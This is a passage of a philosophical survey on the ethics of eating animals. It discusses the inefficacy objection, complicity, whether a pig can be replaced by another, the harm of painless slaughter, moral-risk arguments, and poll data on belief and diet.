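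A purchase could matter even if the exact figure were small. If buying a chicken added only a quarter of a chicken on average, it would be like buying one from a farm where chickens suffered for 10 days rather than the usual 40. Hedden thinks even a hundredth of a chicken might be enough, since a chicken's suffering probably outweighs the extra pleasure of eating a hundred chickens instead of vegetarian meals, though that comparison is debatable. But for chicken and eggs, at least, the objection fails unless shoppers are in much the same position as Richard's customers, and the evidence suggests they usually aren't.

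*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". This raises the question of whether veganism can be defended without showing that they do.

### What it means to support a practice

Regan wrote that it is wrong to buy the products of animal farming because farming routinely violates animals' rights, regardless of what any one purchase changes. A hen's right not to be killed gives people a duty not to kill her, but the shopper hasn't killed anything, so Regan also needs the principle that people must not support a practice that violates rights.

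To support something usually means to help it continue. Budolfson argues that if one purchase can't be expected to change how many chickens a farm raises, then for the same reasons it can't be expected to change how much money the farm makes. The shopper would then not be helping the farmer, and it is unclear in what sense she supports him. Budolfson contrasts her with a man who joins five others in kicking a victim. He violates the victim's rights even if the other five would have done just as much damage without him. But he does something to the victim, while the shopper can't do anything to the hen because it is already dead when she arrives.

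Some philosophers have suggested that it is wrong to benefit from what happened to the hen. Andrew Chignell explores a version on which a meat-eater opportunistically benefits from others' suffering. But benefiting from a wrong can't be wrong in itself. A patient who receives a murder victim's heart benefits from the murder, yet he doesn't act wrongly by accepting it. The account also has trouble distinguishing buying a chicken from taking one out of the supermarket's bin, since both provide a meal that results from the same wrong.

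Adrienne Martin's account better handles the case of someone who eats meat from the bin. As McMullen and Halteman describe it, she thinks that people who buy factory-farmed meat belong to a group of consumers whose function is to signal demand for it. Each of them is complicit in what the group does, whatever her own purchase contributes. Someone who eats from the bin doesn't signal demand, so she isn't a member. Tristram McPherson similarly argues that people who use animal products cooperate with the wrongful parts of the industry's plans. The farmer raises chickens so that people will buy them, and the shopper who buys one does what he planned for. Elizabeth Harman considers whether a shopper might be a joint cause of the harm, even though it would have happened without her and she couldn't have caused it alone.

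These accounts fit what people think about other cases. Most people who object to buying a ticket to a dogfight would still object if they learned that the organisers never cancel because of one empty seat. Budolfson describes a case that also supports them, in which farmers deliberately breed so many surplus animals that no single customer can have any effect. If only effects mattered, the farmers would have made it acceptable to buy their meat by making more animals suffer, which is hard to believe.

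Kagan rejects one version of this idea, which gives each member of a group an equal share of what the group does. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four could have done so. If the fifth could count five of those lives as her share, she could justify helping the group instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. This is a good objection to using shares to measure how much good or harm someone does. It is less of a problem for Martin, who can say being complicit is wrong without saying it is as bad as causing a share of the harm.

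Anyone who relies on complicity has to say which purchases it covers. Ted Warfield points out that some of the money from your phone bill becomes wages, which some of the phone company's employees spend on chicken. McMullen and Halteman estimate that a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, and at most a few dollars on less favourable assumptions. Someone who cares about effects can therefore treat the phone bill as trivial compared with $100 spent on chicken. Regan can't give this answer if he forbids support regardless of its effects. But he could adopt Martin's or McPherson's account of complicity, which would exclude the phone bill because paying it doesn't signal demand for chicken or play any part in a chicken farmer's plans.

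None of these accounts requires animals to have rights. People can object to buying a ticket to a dogfight because they think what happens to the dogs is wrong, even if they don't think dogs have rights. DeGrazia argues only from unnecessary harm. He needs the principle that people should try not to pay for practices that cause it, and he could defend that principle in the same way as Regan. The appeal to free riding doesn't rely on animal rights either. A free rider enjoys something that others make sacrifices for, without doing her part. If a shopper wants factory farming to end but leaves it to others to give up chicken, she may be treating them unfairly. This is a peculiar explanation of what is wrong with buying chicken, because it seems to make the vegans the victims instead of the hens. It also doesn't apply to someone who is happy for the farms to continue.

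A strict utilitarian can't use any of these accounts, because on her view complicity and unfairness matter only through their effects. She can still point to effects outside the supply chain. Singer argues that vegetarian campaigners are more persuasive, partly because they have shown that they are sincere and because nobody can ask them why they object to killing seals but eat pigs. McMullen and Halteman add that restaurants offer more vegetarian dishes as more customers ask for them, which makes it easier for others to change. These are reasons to avoid meat at least in public, though they might not apply to someone who ate it secretly. *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism* (Schwarz 2025) suggests that replies to the inefficacy objection may do more to show that being vegan is morally good than that it is a duty. That seems true of Singer's point about sincerity, but less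 true of the argument from expected effects if a chicken suffers as much as he thinks.

Someone who believes in animal rights can also use the market estimates. Norcross supposed that an American who eats chicken eats about 25 a year. If Norwood and Lusk are right, farmers can be expected to raise and kill about 19 more chickens a year because of that person's purchases. The farmers do the killing, but someone who hires a killer also wrongs the victim, and is still to blame if the order goes through a long chain of middlemen who sometimes fail to pass it on.

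## Painless killing and other cases where rights change the verdict

Most of the arguments so far imply that factory-farming chickens is wrong, so a shopper can stop buying the meat without deciding whether chickens have rights. The question is harder to avoid with some other foods. Suppose a farmer keeps a pig outdoors with other pigs, feeds it well, and kills it at a year old without pain or fear. Someone who believes the pig has a right to life will object, because animals from the most idyllic farms are, as Regan put it, "just as much dead" as any others. Someone who cares only about suffering has no reason to object. But dying might harm the pig even if it has no rights, in which case someone who argues only from harm may object too.

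### Pigs that would not otherwise exist

Defenders of such farms often say that the pig owes its life to them. Leslie Stephen, a British essayist, wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, called this argument "the logic of the larder". Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, quotes Salt's reply that cannibals could say the same if they bred people to eat.

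Salt also thought it was nonsense to compare existing with never having existed. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, partly agrees. A pig that never existed could not have been worse off, so existing can't be better for a pig than never existing. But McMahan thinks existing can still be good for a pig, just as a life of agony can be bad for one, and Stephen probably needed only that claim for his argument.

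Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls Stephen's reasoning the replaceability argument, because it assumes that a farmer who kills one happy animal can make up for the loss by breeding another. Whether a utilitarian should accept it depends on whose happiness she counts. On the total view, she counts all the happiness there will be, including that of animals who exist only because of her choice. On the prior existence view, she counts only the happiness of those who already exist or will exist whatever she does.

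Suppose a farm has room for one pig at a time. The farmer could keep one pig for ten years, or raise ten pigs in succession, killing each at a year old. If every year is equally happy, both plans produce ten pig-years of happiness, but the second also produces meat, which makes it better on the total view. On the prior existence view, killing the first pig deprives it of nine good years, and the later pigs' happiness doesn't make up for that loss.

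Singer sees three limits to the argument as a defence of eating meat. It doesn't cover animals whose lives are bad. It also seems to imply that people should make way for the largest possible number of small, happy animals. A meat-eater could avoid this implication by finding a reason to prefer creating happy people, but most farmland would support more people if they ate plants. Finally, the argument applies to humans with similar minds to those of the animals. Singer imagines parents who have their child cloned and alter the clone so that it never develops beyond infancy. The clone lives happily until a surgeon painlessly kills it for its organs, whose sale pays for new clones. The defence that a farmed pig wouldn't otherwise exist applies to the clones too.

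### Whether one animal can replace another

Singer still thought that some animals were replaceable, partly because of an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One woman doesn't bother to take a pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. Another could avoid the same defect by waiting three months to conceive, but doesn't bother either. Their choices seem equally wrong. Yet the second woman's child can't complain, since a later conception would have produced somebody else. Singer thought that explaining what she did wrong requires considering the child she could have had, which the prior existence view doesn't allow.

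McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, replies that this doesn't support replacing anyone. The second woman will have one child whatever she does, whereas the farmer is choosing whether to create an extra pig. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating a new person who will live to 60. Both add sixty years of life, but hardly anyone thinks we have equally strong reasons to do them.

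Singer didn't think people were replaceable. As a preference utilitarian at the time, he judged acts by whether they satisfied preferences, and most people want to go on living. An animal with no desires about its future has no such preference for the farmer to frustrate. H. L. A. Hart asked why satisfying new people's desires couldn't make up for frustrating one person's desire to live. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good in itself, since nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

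McMahan objects that if satisfying a desire only cancels a debt, nobody's life could be worth living. Singer tried to avoid this result by giving happy lives a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But then enough happy new lives could presumably outweigh one person's desire to live. Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain instead of preferences. Delon writes in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that this view makes people replaceable too, though not as easily as animals with simpler minds.

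Other utilitarians reject replacement altogether. In *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, Sebo describes a disagreement between Kagan, who accepts replacement for animals with no interests in their future, and the philosopher Tatjana Višak. She thinks utilitarians should consider only how things go for particular individuals. On her view, a farmer should make his pigs as happy as possible but has no duty to make as many happy pigs as possible, and the next pig's happiness can't compensate for killing this one.

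If creating a happy pig doesn't benefit it, as Višak holds, then creating a miserable one doesn't seem to harm it, which is a problem for her view. She could say that the farmer must relieve the miserable pig's pain as soon as the pig exists, but this doesn't explain why he shouldn't have bred it. McMahan has a similar problem. He thinks there is a strong reason not to create miserable animals, but in 2008 he saw little or no reason to create happy ones, and he admitted that nobody had explained the difference satisfactorily.

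*Against Animal Replaceability* suggests another way for utilitarians to reject replaceability. A good result can make up for a killing only if the killing causes it, and the paper argues that the new pig's life results from a sequence of acts, not from the killing alone. This argument seems too easy to avoid, because a utilitarian can judge the whole sequence. McMahan warns that a good plan can include a wrong act. It might be right to threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, but if the threat failed, it would be wrong to destroy the other country for no purpose. That is true, but on the total view killing the pig does have a purpose, because it makes room for the next one.

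### What a pig loses by dying

In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley thinks death is bad for an animal whenever its life as a whole would have gone better if it had lived longer. A cow enjoys eating grass, so dying is bad for it if it has more pleasure than pain ahead. This is the deprivation account of the harm of death, and it doesn't involve rights.

The philosopher Christopher Belshaw disagrees because he thinks death is bad only for someone with "categorical" desires, which give her a reason to stay alive. A bedridden woman who is tired of life may want painkillers for as long as she lives without wanting to live in order to take them. Belshaw defends killing animals for food by arguing that death isn't bad for them, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat*. Bradley replies that a cow crossing a field to reach some grass simply wants the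 grass, and if a cannonball kills it on the way, it doesn't get what it wanted.

Even an animal with no desires about the future might have something to lose. Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, imagines a woman so depressed that she has no plans or hopes, but whose family is about to get her treatment that will work. If she dies now, she loses a good future. Harman uses the harm of death to argue against people who condemn factory farms but see nothing wrong with painless slaughter. Her argument goes roughly like this:

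1. If it is wrong to cause an animal intense pain without justification, this is partly because animals have moral status.
2. It is also partly because significantly harming a being with moral status is wrong unless something justifies it.
3. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in the prime of life significantly harms it.
4. So painless killing is also wrong unless something justifies it.

Harman defends step 3 against the objection that the killer only withholds a benefit. She answers that a man who deafens you also only deprives you of something good, yet he harms you. She and McMahan point out that people put their pets through painful surgery to save the animals' lives, which would make no sense if an animal's future counted for little compared with its pain.

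Like Cochrane, McMahan gives less weight to an animal's future because the animal has only weak mental ties to its later self, but he still concludes that painless slaughter is usually wrong. He supposes that an animal provides twenty people with one meal each. They would enjoy a vegetarian meal almost as much, and each spends only a few minutes tasting the meat. The animal loses several years of life, in which it would have eaten several meals a day.

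A steer might provide 1,000 meals rather than twenty. If each meal gives somebody five minutes of slightly greater pleasure, the total is about three and a half days. A steer that could have lived another ten years loses about a thousand times that. Even if we discount that loss very heavily because the steer has a simpler mind, it is greater than the gain unless the extra pleasure is remarkably intense.

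Defenders of the farm will say that this ignores the good life the farmer gave the steer. McMahan replies that animals have no interest in coming into existence but, once they exist, have an interest in staying alive. If the farmer could excuse the killing because he gave the steer its life, parents could excuse killing their children in the same way.

Justice Everywhere's *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?* raises a problem about measuring how much an animal loses when it is killed. The usual method compares the victim's death with the most similar possible world in which the victim goes on living. If the farmer doesn't kill the pig this morning, he may well kill it this afternoon, so perhaps the pig loses only a few hours of life. Justice Everywhere suggests that this method might vindicate humane farming, or that people might need to think differently about death. The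 second option seems better, since a murderer does just as much harm even if an accomplice was waiting to shoot the same person.

### What a right adds to the harm

McMahan reaches his conclusion without giving animals the rights that people have. He thinks it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-olds, but not to kill a third child for the same purpose. So someone can object to killing the happy pig without believing in animal rights. A right would make three differences.

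A right to life would stop the pleasures of many diners from being added together to justify killing an animal. In McMahan's calculation, the steer's interests outweigh the diners' pleasure, but they might not if its meat gave mild pleasure to a million people. A right would also protect animals with little to lose. If an old hen has a month to live and would make a very good dinner for a large family, the family might gain more from eating her than she would lose by being killed, but that wouldn't be enough to override her right to life.

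The third difference concerns replacement. McMahan has come to think there is some reason to create happy individuals, though a weaker one than the reason not to kill. But if killing one person led to the creation of enough happy individuals, their happiness could outweigh even that person's interest in living. He therefore thinks people need to be protected by a constraint against killing, which is close to what most theorists mean by a right. He thinks this constraint is weaker for beings with lower moral status, so the simplest animals may be replaceable. Someone who believes that a pig has a strong right to life gives it nearly the same protection as a person.

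McMahan doubts that animals could have weaker rights than people, because a right whose strength varied with the interest behind it would hardly differ from a duty to respect that interest. This seems wrong, because a steer's right could vary with how much the steer has to lose and still forbid killing it unless the benefit was ten times that loss. A duty simply to weigh interests would allow the killing whenever the benefit was greater than the loss.

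A right not to be killed would not rule out every way of raising animals for meat. McMahan imagines farmers breeding animals that die suddenly while young and healthy, so that nobody has to kill them. He finds it hard to say what would be wrong with this, though he thinks it would be wrong to create people who die at fifty so that others can have their organs. Regan could object to both practices, but he would have to appeal to a right not to be treated as a resource.

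### Eating what somebody else killed

Abelard Podgorski, whose argument Heikkinen examines at length, accepts that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death harms them. He still thinks people may eat animals whose lives were worth living. He argues that when someone buys sausages, the pig is already dead, and the purchase can only lead farmers to breed more pigs. Those pigs have no complaint against the buyer, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed, but they do have one against the farmer, who could have bred them and let them live.

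Podgorski compares this to buying a chocolate bar after an oracle has told you that the purchase will somehow lead to the birth of a boy called Theodore. Theodore's family will beat him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks it is permissible to buy the chocolate.

Heikkinen replies with a story about children bred for their kidneys. The children have painful diseases and die naturally at seven, but their lives are worth living, and those particular children could not have had better ones. Podgorski's reasoning implies that nobody wrongs them. Heikkinen also thinks the reasoning would excuse a ruinous climate policy, since a different policy would have led to different people being born.

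Theodore's family doesn't beat him in order to sell chocolate, but the farmer kills the pig in order to sell sausages. This difference explains why buying the chocolate seems innocent, and why the man who buys sausages takes part in the killing even if he also caused the pig to exist. He can see this without believing in animal rights, as long as he thinks the killing was wrong.

Heikkinen concludes that Podgorski's defence also makes milk worse than meat, which is an odd result for vegetarians. Dairy cows first give birth at about two years old and often produce milk until they are between four and six. That is long enough for farmers to respond to demand by inseminating cows that already exist. Buying milk may therefore harm living cows, while buying beef mostly affects which cattle will exist.

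### Other cases

In the table, the rights view is Regan's later theory, in which animals have a strong right to life and are not resources. The utilitarian accepts the total view. The common-belief argument is DeGrazia's, based on the principle that it is wrong to cause extensive harm that isn't necessary for human life and health.

| Case | Rights view | Utilitarian view | Common-belief argument |
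|---|---|---|---|
| Eating factory-farmed chicken | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Painlessly killing a happy pig and breeding another | Wrong | Permissible | Probably wrong |
| Breeding happy pigs that drop dead young | Wrong | Permissible | Probably permissible |
| Eating a lamb that a car has hit | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Producing eggs or milk on a kind farm that painlessly kills the males | Wrong | Permissible if the lives are good enough | Unclear |
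| Hunting when there is no other food | Probably permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Shooting some deer so that the rest don't starve | Probably wrong | Permissible | Depends on what "unnecessary" means |
| Replacing beef with factory-farmed chicken | Worse | Worse for animals, perhaps better for the climate | Worse |

Killing the happy pig is wrong on DeGrazia's argument only if a painless death counts as extensive harm. If Bradley and Harman are right, it does, and the harm is unnecessary because nobody in a rich country needs the pork. A utilitarian who held the prior existence view would probably also think the killing wrong. The pigs that drop dead are different, because no farmer deprives them of years they could have had.

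Diamond thought it curious that Singer's kind of vegetarian should be "perfectly happy to eat the unfortunate lamb" killed in an accident. Singer answered that this is curious only if vegetarians must think it always wrong to eat meat. Someone who believes in animal rights can agree with him, because the lamb's right was not to be killed, and a passer-by who eats it hasn't killed it. Anyone who still feels uneasy about eating the lamb needs a reason like Diamond's, about what it means to see an animal as a fellow creature.

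Even farms that treat the females well usually kill the male chicks and calves. About half of the chicks that hatch are male, so roughly one chick is killed for each laying hen. A utilitarian can weigh the chick's death against the hen's good life and her hundreds of eggs, but someone who believes the chick has a right to life can't. The common-belief argument has no clear implication here, because the chick loses nearly its whole life but, on McMahan's view, has hardly any mental connection to its future.

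The three views mostly agree about hunting for survival, though Francione would call it excusable rather than right. Stephen's defence doesn't apply to hunting, since wild deer would exist anyway. In 1975 Regan thought a restricted deer season might be justifiable if it prevented much greater evils. His later theory seems to rule this out, because it forbids harming some animals merely to benefit others. Shooting the deer is unnecessary on DeGrazia's definition, since no human's life or health depends on it, but necessary on Engel's if it prevents enough starvation.

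Many people replace beef with chicken for the sake of the climate or their health. A steer provides as much meat as about 200 chickens, so on the rights view the change replaces one wrongful killing with 200. It also means about 8,000 days of suffering if each chicken lives for 40 days on a factory farm, which is far more days than a steer lives. A utilitarian has to weigh that suffering against lower greenhouse gas emissions. If the chickens had happy lives and painless deaths, a utilitarian would have much less to object to, but someone who believes in animal rights would still count 200 wrongful killings.

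### How much meat is in dispute

McMahan says in *Eating meat* that most meat in economically developed societies comes from factory farms. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimated in 2019 that these farms held about 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States and about 74 per cent of farmed land animals worldwide. The American figure was about 70 per cent for cattle, 98 per cent for pigs and over 99.9 per cent for chickens raised for meat. These estimates rely heavily on farm size, so they are only a rough guide to how the animals live.

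At most about one American farmed animal in a hundred, then, could belong in the disputed area. The share of meat is larger, because cattle are more likely to live outside factory farms and each one provides so much of it. Worldwide, up to a quarter of the farmed land animals alive at any one time might qualify, but the share of those slaughtered is smaller because factory-farmed chickens die so young.

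The true shares must be smaller, since an animal can live outside a factory farm and still have a bad life or a painful death. Delon lists castration, the separation of mothers from their young and unreliable labels among the problems with "humane" meat. McMahan expects that if farmers gave animals good lives of a reasonable length, only the rich could eat meat regularly.

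## Deciding what to do while unsure whether animals have rights

A shopper who has followed the arguments so far may still be unsure whether chickens have a right to life, but she has to decide whether to buy chicken. Some philosophers think her doubt is itself a good reason not to buy it.

### The argument from moral risk

*Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) gives a short version of the argument. Someone might think that killing animals for food probably isn't wrong, but she shouldn't be certain of it, and if it is wrong, it is nearly as bad as murder. By killing an animal she risks doing something terrible without any chance of doing something comparably good. In terms of rights, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

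1. There is a fair chance that eating animals violates their rights.
2. If it does, it is seriously wrong.
3. Not eating them is certainly permissible and costs most people little.
4. People shouldn't take a fair chance of doing serious wrong to avoid a small cost.
5. So most people shouldn't eat animals.

Step 4 is plausible for ordinary risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. The first will relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows it isn't the best one. Her choice should depend on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

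*Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* argues that this kind of caution applies more widely than people may think, because disagreement gives them reason to be less sure of their moral views. The paper applies this argument to vegetarianism, abortion and giving to charity.

### A sum about chickens

*Animal Rights* distinguishes two ways to account for the possibility that animals have rights. Under a precautionary principle, people should treat animals as having rights if they might have them. Under an expected-value principle, people should weight those rights by the probability that animals have them. People may want to ignore negligible probabilities under either principle, but philosophers have proposed cut-offs ranging from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. The choice of cut-off matters more under the precautionary principle, because protection drops from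 full to none at that point.

Suppose the shopper thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that chickens have a right to life. To keep suffering out of the sum, suppose also that the chickens she buys live well and die painlessly. She eats 25 a year, so on the market estimates farmers kill about 19 more because of her. Let one unit be the extra pleasure she gets from a chicken dinner instead of a vegetarian one, and say that giving up chicken would cost her 100 units a year. If each killing would violate a right that weighs 1,000 units, the expected wrong is

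0.1 × 19 × 1,000 = 1,900 units.

That is far more than 100, so she should give up chicken. If the right weighs only 10 units, the expected wrong is 19 units, so she may keep eating it.

| Chance that chickens have the right | Weight of the right | Expected wrong | Cost of abstaining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,900 | 100 | Abstain |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 100 | Eat |
| 1% | 1,000 | 190 | 100 | Abstain |
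| 50% | 10 | 95 | 100 | Eat |
| 10%, but she acts as if it were 100% | 10 | 190 | 100 | Abstain |

The last row is the precautionary version, which can condemn eating chicken even when the expected-value version allows it.

The weight of the right makes the most difference here. The shopper's 10 per cent can rise only tenfold before it reaches certainty, while theories about how much an animal's right weighs can differ by a factor of a million. Cutting the probability to 1 per cent doesn't change the verdict if the right is heavy, and raising it to 50 per cent doesn't change the verdict if the right is light. (The cost matters too. If her health would suffer badly without chicken, 100 units is much too low.)

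A weight of 10 seems too low for a right. She would presumably give up chicken for sixty years rather than kill a person, so for her a person's right to life weighs at least 6,000 units. A chicken's would then be less than one six-hundredth as strong, and eleven slightly better dinners would outweigh it. A claim so easily outweighed is hardly a moral right. Someone who thinks chickens have only a claim like that should instead assign a low probability to their having a right to life. But with a weight of 1,000, she may eat chicken only if the probability that chickens have such a right is below about one in 190. She would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that they have no right of that strength, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

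### Why an absolute right breaks the sum

An absolute right has, in effect, infinite weight, and any fraction of infinity, whether ten per cent or a billionth, is still infinite. However unlikely the shopper thought it was that the right existed, she would have to give up chicken, no matter what she had to sacrifice. But harvesting beans might violate a mouse's absolute right, so both meals would be infinitely bad in expectation, and she couldn't choose between them by comparing their expected value.

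The same problem arises with people. Driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and nobody thinks it is wrong for that reason. An absolutist could say that an act is permissible if its chance of violating a right is below some limit, such as 0.1 per cent. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith object to such a limit with a case of two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them, and he may not kill anyone who is endangering others innocently. Each skier's chance of being innocent may be just below the limit, while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The marksman may then shoot either skier but apparently not both, or perhaps he may shoot both with separate bullets but not with a single bullet.

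Another repair caps how much good results can count for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. It is then always wrong to kill one person for certain to save others, but people may run up to a 10 per cent risk of killing someone if they would save enough lives. An absolutist about animals could use the same device, but would then have to argue about finite weights again.

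### Weatherson's steak

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral recklessness is wrong. He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak isn't wrong, which in the story is true, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks Carla shouldn't use the bottle but Martha may eat the steak, because Carla doesn't know what her cake will do to people, whereas Martha knows what happened to the cow and is unsure only how much it matters.

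Weatherson's argument is about motives. A good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake, not because rescuing children is the right thing to do. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests more than her dinner and, in the story, she isn't obliged to. Her only motive for turning down the steak would therefore be to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in calling this motive a fetish. He compares Martha to a man who would rather play video games with his friends, but goes to an art gallery in case some theory about higher pleasures is true.

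But Martha may be worried about the cow. A man who wonders whether he has been taking his wife for granted is thinking about her, not about morality in the abstract, and Martha can wonder in the same way whether she has been giving cows less than they deserve. Weatherson also accepts that the risk of showing a particular vice, such as cowardice, can be a reason not to do something, though perhaps a weak one. Martha has such a reason if she thinks that eating the steak might be callous. Weatherson accepts too that the risk of being wrong about the facts matters, so his argument does not excuse someone who eats shrimps while unsure whether they can feel pain.

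Weatherson's view is less favourable to meat-eaters than it may seem. He describes a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, and sincerely thinks this is right. Weatherson says the father should feel guilty when he realises his mistake. By the same standard, if cows have rights, someone who eats them acts wrongly even if they are 90 per cent sure that cows have no rights.

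Weatherson also objects that people can be unsure how to deal with being unsure. Some philosophers think the shopper should act on whichever moral theory she finds most likely, so she could eat chicken. Others think she should do whatever is most likely to be permissible, so she should abstain, even if the right carries little weight. She would need a further principle to choose between these rules, and she might be unsure about that one too. Andrew Sepielli replies that it may be better to take some of one's doubts into account than none, even if nobody can consider them all. That seems right, since people have to stop deliberating at some point about everything else too.

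### Comparing theories that disagree

The sum about chickens measured a violated right and a missed dinner in the same units. But if the shopper is unsure whether Regan or a utilitarian is right, there may be no fact about how the size of a wrong in Regan's theory compares with the size of one in the utilitarian's. Some philosophers conclude that such sums are meaningless. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend the sums in *Moral Uncertainty*, and philosophers have suggested several ways to find a common scale.

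One way to compare what is at stake under different moral theories is to start from something they agree about. Someone who is sure that welfare has value, but unsure whether beauty does too, can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty has value. This should work fairly well for a shopper who is sure that people have rights and unsure only whether chickens do, because she already has some idea of how important a person's right is compared with a meal. It helps less if a utilitarian suspects that Regan's whole theory might be right. Another proposal adjusts each theory's scale so that the values it assigns vary by the same amount across all possible choices. Each theory then has influence in proportion to its probability, but there is no obvious way to decide how much each possible choice should count when measuring that variation.

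### Carrots, duties to eat meat, and abortion

Very small probabilities cause trouble for expected-value reasoning. If there were a one in a billion chance that a carrot had a right to life weighing a trillion units, eating it would have an expected wrong of 1,000 units, and the shopper ought to give up carrots as well. She could ignore any chance that small, but small risks add up. Someone who took a one in 10,000 risk of disaster every day for thirty years would have about a two in three chance of suffering one. Or she could cap how bad any set of wrongs can be, but then the later victims of a massacre would count for less than the earlier ones. Neither answer is satisfactory, but a 10 per cent chance isn't tiny, since people who wear seat belts guard against much smaller ones.

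Step 3 is also open to dispute. If Zangwill is right that people have a duty to eat animals that have had good lives, abstaining is risky too. The shopper would have to compare the two risks, and failing to bring a happy chicken into existence seems much less serious than violating a chicken's right to life. The problem is worse for legislators. Weatherson points out that banning meat seriously interferes with people's liberty, perhaps without a good enough reason, so a legislator has no safe option.

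Some readers will object that the argument proves too much, since *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to abortion. Moller (2011), in *Abortion and moral risk*, was amazed that audiences consistently responded differently depending on whether the main example was abortion or vegetarianism, and reported palpable hostility when it was abortion. People can consistently accept the argument about meat but reject it about abortion, because continuing an unwanted pregnancy is a far greater burden on a woman than ordering tofu. But they can't reject it about abortion merely because they think abortion is probably permissible, since the shopper thinks the same about eating chicken.

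### What philosophers and the public believe

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, and 26 per cent towards the view that only animal products are. The rest chose veganism or gave another answer. The question didn't mention rights or say what kind of farm the food came from. Still, philosophers' disagreement about meat gives the shopper another reason not to be 99 per cent sure that eating it is fine.

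Many people say animals have rights. Gallup (2015) found that 32 per cent of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people, up from 25 per cent in 2008. Another 62 per cent thought animals deserved some protection but that people could still use them. In a British poll of 2,000 people by Animal Think Tank (2024), a campaign group, one in four said they would support a law protecting all animals from harm, exploitation and killing, even if it meant an end to meat, milk and eggs.

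Far fewer people avoid these foods. The Packer, an American trade paper, reports that 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup in July 2023 that they were vegetarian and 1 per cent vegan, about the same as in 2012 and 2018. Polls for the Vegetarian Resource Group (2025) put vegetarians and vegans together at 3 to 4 per cent of American adults. Even these figures are probably too high. *The Aspirational Plate* (Hankins, 2026) describes a review of 837 nationally representative sources from 58 countries. According to Faunalytics' own post about it, 3.24 per cent of people in North America call themselves vegetarian but only 0.75 per cent abstain from meat.

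So most Americans who say that animals should have the same rights as people must also eat them. The Week's *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people* suggests that either many people aren't sure what they believe, or they think human rights don't include protection against being eaten. More charitably, some people may think a good farmer respects the rights Gallup asked about, which were rights "to be free from harm and exploitation". Others may doubt that their own purchases make any difference.

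Some people probably also agree with radical statements without thinking about what would follow. Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found strong opposition among Americans to aspects of animal farming. But Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* found that only about 20 per cent of one group of 350 Americans, and 8 per cent of another, supported banning slaughterhouses.

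Thoughtlessness is a less likely explanation for professors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments, asking among other things how good or bad it is to regularly eat the meat of mammals. About 60 per cent replied, according to *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009). *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad* (2010) reports that 78 per cent of those who never ate such meat said eating it was bad, as did 32 per cent of those who sometimes ate it. Among the meat-eaters, those who disapproved seemed to eat about as much of it as those who didn't.

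This gap between belief and diet suggests that the argument from moral risk won't change many diets by itself. If people who already believe that animals have rights still eat them, a 10 per cent chance that animals have rights is unlikely to stop anyone else. But the gap doesn't show that eating animals would be permissible if they had rights. Many people who thought slavery was wrong still bought sugar that slaves had grown, and this didn't weaken the slaves' rights.
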